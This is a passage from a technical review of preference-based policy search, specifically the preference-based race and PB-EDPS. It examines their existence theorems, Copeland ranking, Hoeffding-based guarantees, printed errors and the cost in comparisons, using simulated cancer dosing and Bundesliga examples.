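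The proof treats the comparison of policies as a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a rollout, and the player with the better rollout wins a point from the other. A player's expected payoff is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The probability of any sequence of states is a product of transition probabilities, which change continuously with θ under the conditions above, so the payoff also changes continuously. Glicksberg's theorem then guarantees a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium strategies may be probability distributions over policies, so the result needs randomised policies.

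The game is the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage in equilibrium. If one did, the other could copy that player's lottery and break even. An equilibrium lottery therefore has an expected payoff of at least zero against every policy, so no policy beats it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues credit Kreweras (1961) with the original argument, which covers a finite number of actions.

The circle of A, B and C works like rock, paper, scissors, and its equilibrium is to choose each policy with probability 1/3. Against A, this mixture wins with probability 1/2 when it selects A, 4/9 when it selects B and 5/9 when it selects C, which averages to 1/2. The average is also 1/2 against B and against C.

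The theorem does not apply to the group's own test problem. Tumour size and toxicity are real numbers, so the states cannot be listed one by one, which violates the first condition. The second condition also fails because, in the simulator, the dose determines a surviving patient's next tumour size and toxicity exactly. Even a tiny change in the dose therefore leads to a different state, and the probability of reaching the original one drops to zero. CMA-ES also draws its candidates from an unbounded space rather than the compact region the theorem requires. In an earlier manuscript of the article, Busa-Fekete and colleagues replaced the condition on the number of states with a stronger form of continuity, which the simulator does not satisfy either. An unbeaten randomised dosing policy may still exist, but neither version of the theorem proves it.

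The second result covers single policies, without a lottery, and adds two conditions to the existing five. The region of possible θ must be convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. The transition probabilities must also be *uniformly quasiconcave* in θ. Quasiconcave means that, between any two settings of θ, a transition probability never falls below the lower of its values at those settings. Uniformly means that one of the two settings must also give every possible transition at least as high a probability as the other does.

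The paper calls this condition "quite strong", but it holds only if all policies have the same transition probabilities everywhere. From any given state, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to one, so if one policy makes some next state more likely, it must make another less likely. Suppose that a patient in a certain condition survives the month with probability 0.7 under one policy and 0.6 under another. The first policy gives the higher probability of survival and the second gives the higher probability of death, so the condition fails. When the condition does hold, all policies tie, since the judge looks only at states, and every policy is a Condorcet winner. The second result is correct, but it applies only in this case, so it gives no reason to expect a single best policy in a real problem.

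Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call the lack of a well-defined optimum a crucial issue. They write that the 2014 article, which Weng co-wrote, "circumvented" it with criteria from voting theory, and that later work solved it by looking for the randomised policy itself, as Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues did in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*. Randomisation can also make the calculation easier. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, studied a broad family of pairwise criteria in decision trees, which map out a sequence of choices and chance events. Finding the best plan without randomisation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for large trees, but the best randomised plan can be found efficiently.

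### Problems that the Copeland ranking leaves open

The preference-based search never considers a randomised policy, because every candidate, including the one it returns, is a single θ. Adding the equilibrium mixture of A, B and C to the candidates would not help, because Copeland's rule would rank it last. The mixture ties with all three, so it scores 0, while A, B and C each score 1. It is still a Condorcet winner under the article's definition, which allows ties, but the Copeland score counts only wins. Busa-Fekete and colleagues state that a Condorcet winner always comes first in the Copeland ranking, but this holds only without exact ties. They exclude such ties from their analysis of the race, arguing that a win probability of exactly one half almost never occurs in practice. An equilibrium mixture, however, ties by construction with every policy it uses.

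It is also doubtful whether a hospital would want the mixture. Its outcomes are the numbers from 1 to 9, all equally likely, so its mean is 5, the same as that of each of the three rules. Its one advantage is that no rule beats it. That matters against an opponent who picks a policy in response, but a doctor treating a patient has no such opponent. The existence theorem gives "best" a meaning, but the policy it describes need not help patients more than the others do.

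A second problem, as the group points out, is that a policy's Copeland score depends on its rivals. A ranks first when only A and B are in the race, but adding C produces a three-way tie. If a near-copy of C with the outcomes 3.1, 5.1 and 7.1 then joins, it beats A and loses to B, just as C does, and it also beats C. B and the near-copy then have scores of 2, while A and C have scores of 1. A race for two places would keep B and drop A, even though A beats B. Near-copies are likely in an evolution strategy, because its candidates become more alike as the search converges. The other two rankings also depend on the rivals, so switching to one of them would not remove the problem. A policy's expected return does not depend on which other policies are in the race.

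The lack of a fixed score matters even more from one generation to the next, because the Smith set guarantee covers only candidates that compete in the same race. Suppose the search starts at A, with outcomes 2, 4 and 9, then moves to C, which beats A, and then to B, which beats C. Next it finds a policy with outcomes 1.9, 3.9 and 8.9, which beats B with probability 5/9. Each policy beats the one before it, but every outcome of the last policy is slightly worse than the corresponding outcome of A. This could not happen in a search that ranked policies by their true expected returns, because each new policy would have a higher expected return than the one before.

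Nobody has shown that the preference-based search goes backwards in this way. CMA-ES shortens its steps when they cancel out, so a search caught in a circle might slow down and settle inside it, but there is no proof that it would stop at a good policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a single generation, and they leave the convergence of the whole search to future work. They also concede that Copeland's ranking is "not necessarily an optimal surrogate" for the pairwise preferences and that voting theory offers many alternatives.

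How much this matters depends on how often circles occur, and the group's experiments provide little evidence about that. In their tests with artificial distributions, the option with the higher mean always beats the one with the lower mean, so circles could not occur. They did not report whether any circles appeared among the dosing policies.

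## How does the preference-based race work, and what does it guarantee?

The preference-based race (PBR) picks κ policies out of K without using returns. It compares rollouts in pairs, estimates how often each policy beats each of the others, and keeps sampling until it can separate the κ policies with the highest Copeland scores from the rest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues turned EDPS into PB-EDPS by changing one line of the algorithm, the call to the numerical race. In each generation, CMA-ES passes its λ new policies to PBR as the K candidates, with κ = μ, and PBR returns them in ranked order.

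### Estimating a win probability

Suppose that policies X and Y have each produced n rollouts. PBR compares every rollout of X with every rollout of Y and averages the results:

Ŝ(X, Y) = (1/n²)·Σᵢ Σⱼ I(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where I is 1 if the judge prefers X's rollout, 0 if the judge prefers Y's, and ½ if the two are incomparable. Statisticians call this average the Mann-Whitney statistic and use it to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Its expected value is the true win probability S(X, Y).

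Ten rollouts of each policy give 100 comparisons, but these are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. If Y leads to exactly the same outcome every time, for example, each rollout of X beats either all ten of Y's rollouts or none of them. The 100 comparisons then contain only ten independent results. The race therefore relies on a bound that Hoeffding proved in 1963,

P(|Ŝ − S| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²),

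which is the same as the bound for n independent comparisons.

The bound contains n rather than n² because it comes from sets of n independent comparisons. The comparisons form a table with a row for each rollout of X and a column for each rollout of Y. The main diagonal pairs each rollout of X with a different rollout of Y, so its n comparisons are independent and their average obeys Hoeffding's ordinary inequality. Shifting the diagonal sideways, with wraparound at the edge, divides the whole table into n such sets. The estimate Ŝ is the average of the n diagonal averages. These depend on each other, but averaging them cannot weaken the bound. Hoeffding's proof limits the expected value of an exponential function of the error, and because that function is convex, its expected value is no larger for the average of several errors than for a single one.

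The estimate is often more precise than the bound implies. When two policies have the same continuous distribution of outcomes, the variance of Ŝ is about 1/(6n), compared with 1/(4n) for n independent comparisons. PBR does not use this lower variance. A Bernstein bound would use the observed variance, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues argued in the ICML paper that it would not be tighter here, because results between 0 and 1 vary too much relative to their range. They were more interested in trying one in the 2014 article, but noted that incomparable rollouts make the variance harder to estimate.

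### One round of the race

PBR runs in rounds. It starts with every pair of policies open, meaning that it has yet to determine which of the two beats the other.

1. **Run.** Each policy that belongs to at least one open pair produces one new rollout.
2. **Compare.** PBR updates the estimated win probability of each open pair, comparing the new rollouts with each other and with the earlier ones.
3. **Add a margin.** After n rounds, the interval around each estimate has the half-width c = √(ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2n)).
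4. **Count.** If the whole interval for X against Y lies above ½, X has a certain win and Y has a certain loss. ("Certain" here allows for the permitted chance of error δ.)
5. **Select and discard.** PBR uses these counts to decide which policies must be among the best κ and which cannot be.
6. **Close pairs.** A pair closes when its interval no longer contains ½, or when PBR has selected or discarded both policies.

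The race ends when no open pairs remain or when it reaches the cap of n_max rollouts per policy.

The preference-based race uses the half-width formula from the numerical Hoeffding race, with the range R set to 1 and the confidence level adjusted for K²n_max intervals. The range is always 1 because a comparison scores between 0 and 1, so the user no longer has to know the limits of the returns.

Step 5 works because the counts put limits on each Copeland score. If policy i has wᵢ certain wins and lᵢ certain losses, its score is at least wᵢ and at most K − 1 − lᵢ. PBR can therefore safely apply two rules:

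- Select i if wᵢ is greater than K − 1 − lⱼ for at least K − κ other policies j.
- Discard i if K − 1 − lᵢ is less than wⱼ for at least κ other policies j.

These rules are the same as those of the numerical race, except that they use limits on the Copeland score instead of the expected return. Unlike the numerical race, PBR may have to keep running a policy it has already selected or discarded, because an unresolved comparison with a policy that is still undecided can change the undecided policy's score.

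### A race between four policies

Suppose policies E, F, G and H compete for two places, with δ = 0.05 and a cap of 100 rollouts. To keep the comparisons simple, the judge rates each outcome from 1 to 9. The policies' rollouts get 8, 6, 7 and 2, respectively, in the first round, and 9, 7, 3 and 4 in the second. The table shows the estimated probability that the first policy in each pair wins, and the true value to which the estimate later converges.

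| Pair | After round 1 | After round 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E against F | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| E against G | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| E against H | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| F against G | 0 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| F against H | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| G against H | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The figure of 0.625 comes from four comparisons. F's 6 loses to G's 7 and beats G's 3, while F's 7 ties with G's 7 and beats G's 3. Counting the tie as half a win, F has 2½ wins out of 4.

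The half-width is 2.35 after the first round and 1.66 after the second, so every interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and PBR makes no decisions. Even a policy that wins every comparison gets its first certain win only when the half-width falls below ½, which takes 23 rounds. Suppose the estimates have reached their true values by then and stay there. The race continues as follows.

| Round | Half-width | New certain wins | Decision |
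|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.409 | E over H | None |
| 43 | 0.359 | E over G, F over H | None |
| 62 | 0.299 | F over G | PBR selects E and F and discards G and H |

After round 43, E has two certain wins, but G could still beat both F and H and also finish with two. In round 62, G has its second certain loss, so neither G nor H can win more than one contest. E and F now have two certain wins each, and the race ends after 248 rollouts, compared with 400 if every policy had run 100 times.

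PBR fills the two places without determining whether E beats F. But E and F have the same number of certain wins, so an arbitrary tie-break determines which gets the larger weight in the CMA-ES update (commonly 0.73 against 0.27 when there are two places).

### Slips in the printed rules

The published selection rules differ from the two above. In the ICML paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues select a policy if its certain wins exceed K − lⱼ for more than K − κ policies. This is safe but too strict, since it requires one more win and one more outranked rival than necessary. With four policies in a clear order and two places to fill, the rule never selects a policy. Under this rule, the race above would keep the pairs E–F and G–H open until it reached the cap, after 400 rollouts.

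The 2014 article uses the same inequalities as the ICML paper, but the symbol that stood for losses now stands for wins. As printed, the "select" rule therefore picks policies that lose a lot. The article also states the stopping condition correctly in terms of wins and losses, so the mistake probably arose when the group rewrote the algorithm for publication.

Swapping the labels alone does no harm, because PBR treats selected and discarded policies alike when it closes pairs, and it bases the final ranking on certain wins. But the swap also gives each rule the wrong threshold. The printed rules are still safe with seven candidates and three places, the group's settings in the 2014 cancer experiments. With ten candidates and two places, however, they could treat a policy as settled when it certainly outranks only three others, and the race could then end without finding the best two.

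The group also adapted three refinements from EDPS. The first keeps each pair's tightest bounds so far, even if a later estimate gives looser ones. This helps in a numerical race, which compares the intervals of different policies with each other. It cannot change any decision in PBR, which only checks whether a pair's interval has moved past ½ and closes the pair as soon as it has. The second reduces the allowance of K²n_max as the race settles more policies. (The printed formula multiplies by the number of settled policies, which is zero at the start, so the correct factor must be the number of unsettled ones.) The third adjusts the cap between generations, as in EDPS, but by a factor of 1.25 and up to a maximum of 100.

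### The guarantee for one race

Theorem 7 of the 2014 article states when PBR finds the right policies. Let Δᵢⱼ = S(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) − ½ be the distance of a pair's win probability from one half, and let

nᵢ = ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (4·minⱼ Δᵢⱼ²), rounded up,

where the minimum picks out policy i's closest contest. The theorem has two conditions: no win probability is exactly ½, and every nᵢ is at most n_max. Under these conditions, PBR returns the κ policies with the highest Copeland scores with probability at least 1 − δ, and it uses at most n₁ + … + n_K rollouts.

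The first of the proof's two parts shows that the selection is correct. Each interval excludes the true win probability with probability at most δ/(K²n_max), and a race computes at most K²n_max intervals, so by the union bound they are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ. When they are all correct, every certain win is a real one. The union bound holds even though the estimates for different pairs share rollouts and so depend on each other.

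The other part of the proof bounds the number of rollouts. The confidence intervals narrow as n grows, and each eventually excludes ½, which decides that comparison. A policy needs no more rollouts once all its comparisons are decided, so the number it needs depends on the comparison whose true value is closest to ½.

The condition about ties is necessary because a correct interval for a tied pair always contains ½. Near-ties cause almost as much trouble, since halving the distance Δ quadruples the number of rollouts. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey of the field, point out that a tiny change in a win probability near ½ can greatly alter the Copeland ranking, and that the number of comparisons needed to get the ranking right may therefore become arbitrarily large. The group's 2014 paper on ranking contained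 a remedy. It treats any contest within a margin ε of ½ as too close to call, and it ranks one option above another only if the first has more clear wins than the second would have after winning all its close contests. (The survey prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would allow two options to rank above each other.)

The condition on the cap is stricter than necessary because it requires every contest to be decidable, including those that do not affect the selection. In the example with four policies, E beats F with probability 0.60, which gives nᴱ = 277. The theorem does not apply because this is well above the cap of 100, yet the race ends with the correct selection after 62 rounds. The union bound gives a more useful guarantee that does not depend on the cap. With the safe selection rules, the probability that a race closes all its pairs and returns a wrong selection is at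 most δ.

Corollary 9 extends the guarantee to the Smith set, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. Under the conditions of Theorem 7, with probability at least 1 − δ, the output contains the whole Smith set if the set has at most κ members, and lies inside it otherwise. This holds because every member of the Smith set has a higher Copeland score than any non-member.

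The circle of dosing rules A, B and C, with D losing to all three, illustrates both cases. A race for three places returns A, B and C. It only has to establish that each of them beats D, which takes 216 rounds if the estimates match the true values, the cap is 250 and δ is 0.05. A race for two places returns two of A, B and C, but it needs a far higher cap to decide the close contests among them. With a cap of 2,500, it takes about 2,300 rounds to establish that the three are tied, and then chooses two of them arbitrarily.

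### The 2013 version

Busa-Fekete and colleagues originally designed PBR for options that may produce no result without an opponent, such as football teams. The ICML version therefore makes a new comparison for each open pair in every round and estimates the win probability as the average of these results. For policies, every comparison would require two new rollouts, which would never be reused. The ICML paper mentioned comparing all rollouts with each other as a special case for options that can be sampled one at a time, and the 2014 article made this the main method.

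| | ICML paper, 2013 | Journal article, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence in round n | One fresh comparison for each open pair, in each order | One rollout per policy, giving 2n − 1 new comparisons per open pair |
| First round with four policies | 12 comparisons, using 24 rollouts | 6 comparisons, using 4 rollouts |
| What the theorem counts | Comparisons | Rollouts |
| Constant in the theorem | 1/(2Δ²) | 1/(4Δ²) |
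| Ranking at the cap | By estimated wins | By certain wins |

The 2014 version saves rollouts, but the judge must make more comparisons with each round. This is a good tradeoff when a computer applies a fixed rule, as in the dosing problem, but a poor one when a person has to watch the rollouts.

Theorem 1 of the ICML paper also assumes that there are no exact ties. It limits the expected number of comparisons to

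Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2Δᵢⱼ²),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different options and each term is rounded up. If no pair needs more than n_max comparisons, the race fails to find a correct selection with probability at most δ.

The sum has K(K − 1) terms, so the bound grows with the square of the number of options. In the 2018 survey, Busa-Fekete and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of assumptions about the win probabilities. If all preferences came from a single underlying order, A beating B and B beating C would also be evidence about how A compares with C, and methods that assume such an order need only about K·log K comparisons. PBR allows cyclic preferences, so it cannot infer anything about one pair from the others.

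### The constant in Theorem 7 is too small

The two theorems use the same half-width, but the constant in the 2014 theorem is half as large. Even if an estimate equals the true win probability, its interval excludes ½ only when the half-width is less than the distance |Δ|. This requires

n > ln(2K²n_max/δ) / (2Δ²),

which is twice the number in Theorem 7.

A race between two policies shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose X wins every comparison against Y, so Δ = ½, and let δ = 0.05 and the cap be 12 rollouts per policy. The logarithm is then 7.56, and the formula gives 8 rollouts per policy, which is within the cap. According to the theorem, PBR chooses X with probability at least 0.95 after at most 16 rollouts in total. But even after 12 rollouts per policy the half-width is 0.56, so the interval around the estimate of 1 still contains ½. The race therefore reaches the cap with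 no certain wins, and the printed algorithm returns the two policies in arbitrary order.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the same constant in an earlier manuscript of the article, so it is not a typesetting error. The argument holds if nᵢ is replaced with 2·ln(2K²n_max/δ)/Δ² rollouts, eight times the published number. The larger number is needed because the centre of a correct interval can be up to a full half-width away from the true value, so the interval is sure to exclude ½ only once its half-width is less than half of |Δ|.

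The 2013 constant is about right as an average, because estimates err in both directions and some races finish early by luck. The expected number of fresh comparisons for a pair is at most the term in Theorem 1 plus roughly 1/|Δ|. This bound follows from Wald's identity, which relates the average total of a random sum to the average number of its terms. The mistake in the 2014 theorem therefore affects how high the cap must be and how many rollouts a race may need, but not whether its intervals are valid.

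### When the race reaches its cap

If some pairs are still undecided when the race reaches its cap, the guarantee no longer applies, but CMA-ES still needs a ranking. The 2014 algorithm sorts the policies by their number of certain wins. This rule was deliberate, since Busa-Fekete and colleagues had already described it in words in the 2013 workshop paper. The ICML version instead counts estimated wins, which are contests whose estimate is above ½, however wide the interval.

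The difference is large when there are few rollouts. If the race between E, F, G and H had a cap of 2, no policy would have a certain win, and the 2014 rule would return the four in arbitrary order. Ranking them by estimated wins would give the correct order, since E has three, F two, G one and H none. The numerical race in EDPS also uses its estimates when it reaches the cap.

PB-EDPS begins with a cap of 3, so this happens in its first generations. In the cancer experiments, which use seven candidates and δ = 0.2, no policy can have a certain win until the cap reaches 19, even if it wins every comparison. The cap grows by a quarter after each unfinished race, so it needs at least seven increases to reach 19. Until then, all the candidates are tied at zero certain wins and their ranking is arbitrary. CMA-ES draws them all from the same distribution, so this ranking contains no information,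 and the mean takes a random step.

The problem remains at the maximum cap of 100. The half-width is still 0.23, so a policy needs an estimated win probability above 0.73 to get a certain win. As the search converges, the candidates are likely to be closer than this, and the printed rule again gives no basis for ranking them, although 100 rollouts per policy provide plenty of evidence about which is better.

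Busa-Fekete and colleagues do not specify how their program broke ties. If it used the estimated wins, as the ICML version does, the search would have received useful rankings from the first generation. Implementations of PB-EDPS should break ties by estimated wins, since this requires no further rollouts and does not affect the guarantee for races that finish before the cap.

### From one race to a whole search

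Both theorems and the corollary concern a single race, which corresponds to one generation of the search. With δ = 0.2, each race could have up to a 20% chance of a wrong selection even if it finishes before the cap, and a search runs many races. Correct selections in every generation would not prove that the mean moves towards a good policy, because a race only identifies the best of the candidates it receives.

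Busa-Fekete and colleagues doubt that each selection needs to be so reliable, since later generations can correct a poor choice. A larger δ would shorten the races and leave more rollouts for further generations, and they suggest adjusting δ to balance the two. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's mountain car results, where larger values of δ led to faster learning, are consistent with this. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also propose accepting a selection that is only approximately the best κ, so that the race doesn't use most of its rollouts to separate policies that are almost equally good.

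## How many trials and judgements did it need?

The preference-based race requires both rollouts and comparisons. In their 2014 experiments, Busa-Fekete and colleagues counted only the rollouts. That was reasonable for the dosing problem, where a computer simulates the patients and a fixed rule compares them. With a human judge, the comparisons would take far more effort than the rollouts.

### The two costs in one generation

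Each generation in the 2014 dosing experiments had seven policies, and the cap could rise to 100 rollouts per policy. A race that reaches this cap uses 7 × 100 = 700 rollouts. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and for each pair the race compares all 100 rollouts of one policy with all 100 of the other, for a total of 21 × 100 × 100 = 210,000 comparisons.

A computer makes these judgements in moments. A person who took ten seconds over each would need 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks, for a single generation. The next generation consists of new policies, so the judging would have to start again. Wirth and colleagues criticise methods that query every pair of rollouts because they ignore that a preference can take more effort to obtain than a rollout.

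The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of rollouts. Doubling the length of a race doubles the rollouts but quadruples the comparisons. If a pair's win probability is half as far from 0.5, the race takes four times as many rollouts and therefore 16 times as many comparisons.

Most of these comparisons add nothing to the guarantee. The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of rollouts per policy. Comparing X's first rollout with Y's first, X's second with Y's second, and so on would give an interval of the same width. With 100 rollouts per policy, this takes 2,100 comparisons for all 21 pairs. The other 207,900 make the estimates steadier but do not narrow the intervals.

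The table compares four ways to reach the same interval. The last one sorts the rollouts to get the result of every pairwise comparison, so it works only if the judge can place them all on a single scale. The dosing rule leaves too many rollouts incomparable for this to work.

| Method | Rollouts | Comparisons | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every rollout with every rollout of the other policies (2014 article) | 700 | 210,000 | 583 hours |
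| Match rollouts one to one | 700 | 2,100 | 6 hours |
| Use two new rollouts for each comparison | 4,200 | 2,100 | 6 hours |
| Sort all the rollouts | 700 | about 6,000 | 17 hours |

### What 100 rollouts can decide

The group did not publish how often its races finished before the cap, but the published half-width formula gives a good idea. The figures below use that formula with the group's settings of K = 7 and δ = 0.2, and assume that each estimate equals the true win probability and that the cap is just high enough.

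| Win probability of the better policy | Rollouts needed per policy | Comparisons for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 361 |
| 90% | 30 | 900 |
| 80% | 57 | 3,249 |
| 70% | 140 | 19,600 |
| 60% | 633 | about 400,000 |
| 56% (5/9) | 2,255 | about 5.1 million |

With a cap of 100, the race can therefore settle only pairs in which one policy wins more than about 73 per cent of the time. The last row gives the margin in the circle of dosing rules A, B and C. Even if those three were the only candidates, the race would need about 1,960 rollouts of each, and 11.5 million comparisons, to establish the circle. In a generation of seven, running every policy 2,255 times would take more rollouts than the 10,000 the group allowed for the entire search.

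The dosing problem makes a win rate of 73 per cent very hard to reach. When a patient dies, the policy can at best tie, which counts as half a win. If a fraction s of a policy's patients survive, its win probability is at most s + ½(1 − s) = (1 + s)/2, which it reaches only against a rival whose patients all die. To exceed 73 per cent, more than 46 per cent of its patients must survive. Every method's average survival stayed below 20 per cent in one of the 2014 article's two experiments and below about 45 per cent in the other.

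If the program followed the published formulas, its races almost never established which of two policies was better. Distinguishing a policy with 20 per cent survival from one with 10 per cent would take about 2,800 rollouts of each if the judge cannot rank the survivors. Any progress must have come from how the program ordered policies without certain wins, or from narrower intervals than the published ones.

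### The cost of a whole search

If no race finishes early, as the calculation above suggests, the cap rises from 3 to 100 and 10,000 rollouts allow about 25 generations. These generations require about 2.5 million comparisons, which would take a person roughly three and a half working years at ten seconds each. Matching the rollouts one to one would reduce this to 30,000 comparisons, or about two working weeks, which is still a lot of judging for a policy with only two parameters.

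Finding good settings took additional rollouts. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tried eight initial step sizes and five values of δ, with 100 training runs for each combination. If each run used the full 10,000 rollouts, the search took 40 million. They scored the results by expected return and gave PB-EDPS the settings that worked best for EDPS, the numerical method. This kind of tuning isn't possible without a reward function.

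The 2013 workshop experiments had a smaller budget of 5,000 rollouts, but the cap on rollouts per policy started at 40. With six policies and δ = 0.1, even the first race could rank a pair of policies if one won more than 86 per cent of their comparisons. That race used up to 240 rollouts and 24,000 comparisons. Starting the cap at 3 means the first generations need far fewer rollouts and comparisons, but their races cannot rank any pair.

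### How much did the cost-saving measures save?

The three refinements the group adapted from Heidrich-Meisner and Igel differ greatly in how much they save. Intersecting each new confidence interval with the earlier ones saves nothing in the preference-based race.

As the race settles more policies, the dynamic correction of δ reduces the number of intervals the race allows for. With K = 7 policies and a cap of n_max = 100, the basic allowance is K²n_max = 4,900 intervals. Under the corrected version of the dynamic formula, the allowance starts at 4,200 and would end at 2,700 if the race settled five policies after 50 rounds.

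This saves little because the allowance appears inside a logarithm. In that example, the half-width after 100 rollouts falls from 0.232 to 0.226, equivalent to saving about 6 per cent of the rollouts. Cutting the allowance to a tenth would reduce the half-width only to 0.206. The race could do this by testing the pairs ten times, after 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 rollouts, following the quadratic schedule that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel favoured. Even a race that tested each of the 21 pairs only once, after the last rollout, would have a half-width of 0.16.

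The adaptive cap reduces the number of rollouts the most. If every race ran to a fixed cap of 100, 10,000 rollouts would cover 14 generations instead of 25. The extra generations come early in the search, when the candidates are likely to differ most. Later, the adaptive cap stops saving rollouts. In the single runs that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel plotted for their numerical race, the cap was low at first but was at its maximum of 50 for most of the final phase.

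A Bernstein bound was the other obvious way to shorten the races. In *Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for U-Statistics*, Peel, Anthoine and Ralaivola (2010) had already derived such bounds for U-statistics, the family of averages that includes the race's estimates, and had suggested using them in races. Their bounds apply to symmetric functions, whereas the race compares samples from two different policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues thought a two-sample version was possible, but it would need an estimate of how much the comparison results vary and a confidence bound for that estimate. They called this a "non-trivial problem".

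They probably lost little by leaving it unsolved. With the constants that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel used, the second term of the Bernstein bound alone is 0.34 after 100 rollouts, well above the Hoeffding half-width of 0.23. The Bernstein bound would help in much longer races, especially if most rollouts were incomparable. In the earlier example where 62 per cent of comparisons had no winner, the results have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so in a long enough race the interval would be about 40 per cent narrower than Hoeffding's.

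### A contest with the numerical race

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tested the race on artificial options with numerical outcomes, where they could compare it with the Hoeffding race. Both races had to pick the best 5 of 10 options, with δ = 0.05 and a cap of 300 samples per option. A sample here is one random number, which takes the place of a rollout. The group used two kinds of distribution:

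- **Normal.** Each option's outcomes followed a bell curve with a mean drawn at random between 0 and k/2 and a variance drawn between 0 and 1.
- **Bernoulli with drift.** Each outcome was 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus a fixed bonus for that option, drawn between 0 and k/10.

The difficulty setting k ran from 1 to 10, and higher values spread the options further apart. For each value, the group generated 1,000 problems and averaged how many samples each race used and what share of the true top five it found. The preference-based race used significantly fewer samples than the Hoeffding race, and its accuracy was similar or better in most cases. The ICML paper had reported a similar advantage for all three ranking rules, in tests that also included uniform distributions.

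The authors warn that the two races solve different problems, although ranking by means and by Copeland scores gives the same order for these distributions. They attribute the result to the efficiency of the Mann-Whitney statistic, which can vary less than an average. That can explain only part of the result, because neither race uses the observed variance to set its intervals.

The range of the outcomes better explains the result for the normal distributions. A Hoeffding race requires known limits on the outcomes, but a normal distribution has none, so the group assumed a range of 8. With the correction described earlier for numerical races, the half-width after 300 samples is 1.12, and the race can separate two options only if their averages differ by more than 2.2. For k up to 4, the true means are never more than 2 apart, so the Hoeffding race will almost always use all 3,000 samples.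 The preference-based race has a half-width of 0.15 at that point, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 between the means of two options with a variance of ½ each.

This advantage holds when nobody knows how large or small an outcome can be, but much of it comes from comparison with a weak numerical race. No variance in this test exceeded 1, and a numerical race that used this fact could have had intervals a quarter as wide.

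The Bernoulli test favours comparisons even more. An option with a slightly larger bonus than another wins if both draw the same value or if it alone draws 1. As long as the bonuses differ by less than 1, its win probability is exactly 75 per cent, however small the difference. If the estimates are accurate, the preference-based race can settle such a pair after 112 samples of each option. The Hoeffding race needs a difference of at least 0.28 between the averages after 300 samples, but at k = 1 the bonuses differ by less than 0.1. The constant win probability also explains why the preference-based race used about the same number of samples at every difficulty, as the authors noted. Few real policies differ by a small bonus that never varies, so this result is weak evidence about policy search.

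Adding the dynamic correction and the intersection of intervals reduced the number of samples both races needed, but the Hoeffding race improved more. Busa-Fekete and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the preference-based race must keep sampling some options it has already selected or discarded. In addition, the intersection helps only the Hoeffding race.

These results count only samples. If the preference-based race ran all ten options to the cap, it would compare each of the 45 pairs 90,000 times, or make about 4 million comparisons in total. The Hoeffding race makes no such comparisons. Comparing random numbers takes almost no computation, so the test was a fair measure of sampling, but it does not show that the method would require little work from a human judge.

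### Replaying the Bundesliga

Busa-Fekete and colleagues did count comparisons in the ICML paper's football experiment. The race had to find the best three of the eight Bundesliga teams, with δ = 0.1. The program simulated each match by drawing at random, with replacement, from the pair's 20 real results. The correct top three under each ranking rule was therefore known in advance, and a run counted as accurate only if it found all three teams.

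The group tried caps from 100 to 10,000 matches per pair, with 100 runs at each cap, and compared the race with uniform sampling, which keeps playing every pair. With a high enough cap, the race found the right teams in at least 90 per cent of runs, as δ = 0.1 requires. It reached about the same accuracy as uniform sampling with roughly a tenth of the comparisons.

Even a tenth of the matches that uniform sampling takes would fill about a thousand seasons of real football. The algorithm samples each pair of teams in both orders, so uniform sampling with a cap of 10,000 per ordered pair takes 560,000 matches. A tenth of that is 56,000, and these eight teams play each other 56 times in a season.

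Some pairs might remain undecided even at the cap of 10,000 matches. With 20 recorded matches and draws counted as half a win, the closest possible contest that is not a tie has a win probability of 52.5 per cent, and settling it under the race's formula would take about 13,000 matches. The race can still pick the right teams at the cap because this version ranks them by estimated wins, and by then the estimates are very good.

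### Proposals for cutting the cost

Busa-Fekete and colleagues ended the 2014 article with several ideas for making the method more efficient. Accepting less certainty in each generation, by raising δ, would save few rollouts under the published formula because δ is also inside the logarithm. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would reduce the half-width after 100 rollouts from 0.232 to 0.222, and the rollouts needed for a given pair by about 8 per cent. The search could save many more rollouts by accepting more errors, with a low cap on rollouts and a ranking of the policies by their estimated wins, but the selection would then have no guarantee.

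Their idea of accepting a set of policies that is only close to the best would save more rollouts. With a tolerance of 0.1, the race could stop once the results showed that a policy's win probability against a rival was at least 0.4. It could then settle even an exact tie in about 630 rollouts per policy, which the existing race can never do. To finish within 100 rollouts, though, the race would need a tolerance of about 0.23, so it might treat two policies as equal when one wins nearly three quarters of the time.

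Only the remaining proposal addressed the comparisons themselves. The authors acknowledged that each comparison could be expensive if the judge were a complex simulator or a human expert, and suggested training a model on the judge's earlier answers to replace at least some later queries. If a person judged 2,100 of the 210,000 comparisons in a full generation, the model would have to supply the other 99 per cent. The race's guarantee would then apply to the judge's preferences only as far as the model reproduced them. More rollouts would not correct a systematic error in the model, because the intervals would narrow around the model's win probabilities.

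## What did the simulated cancer treatment experiments show?

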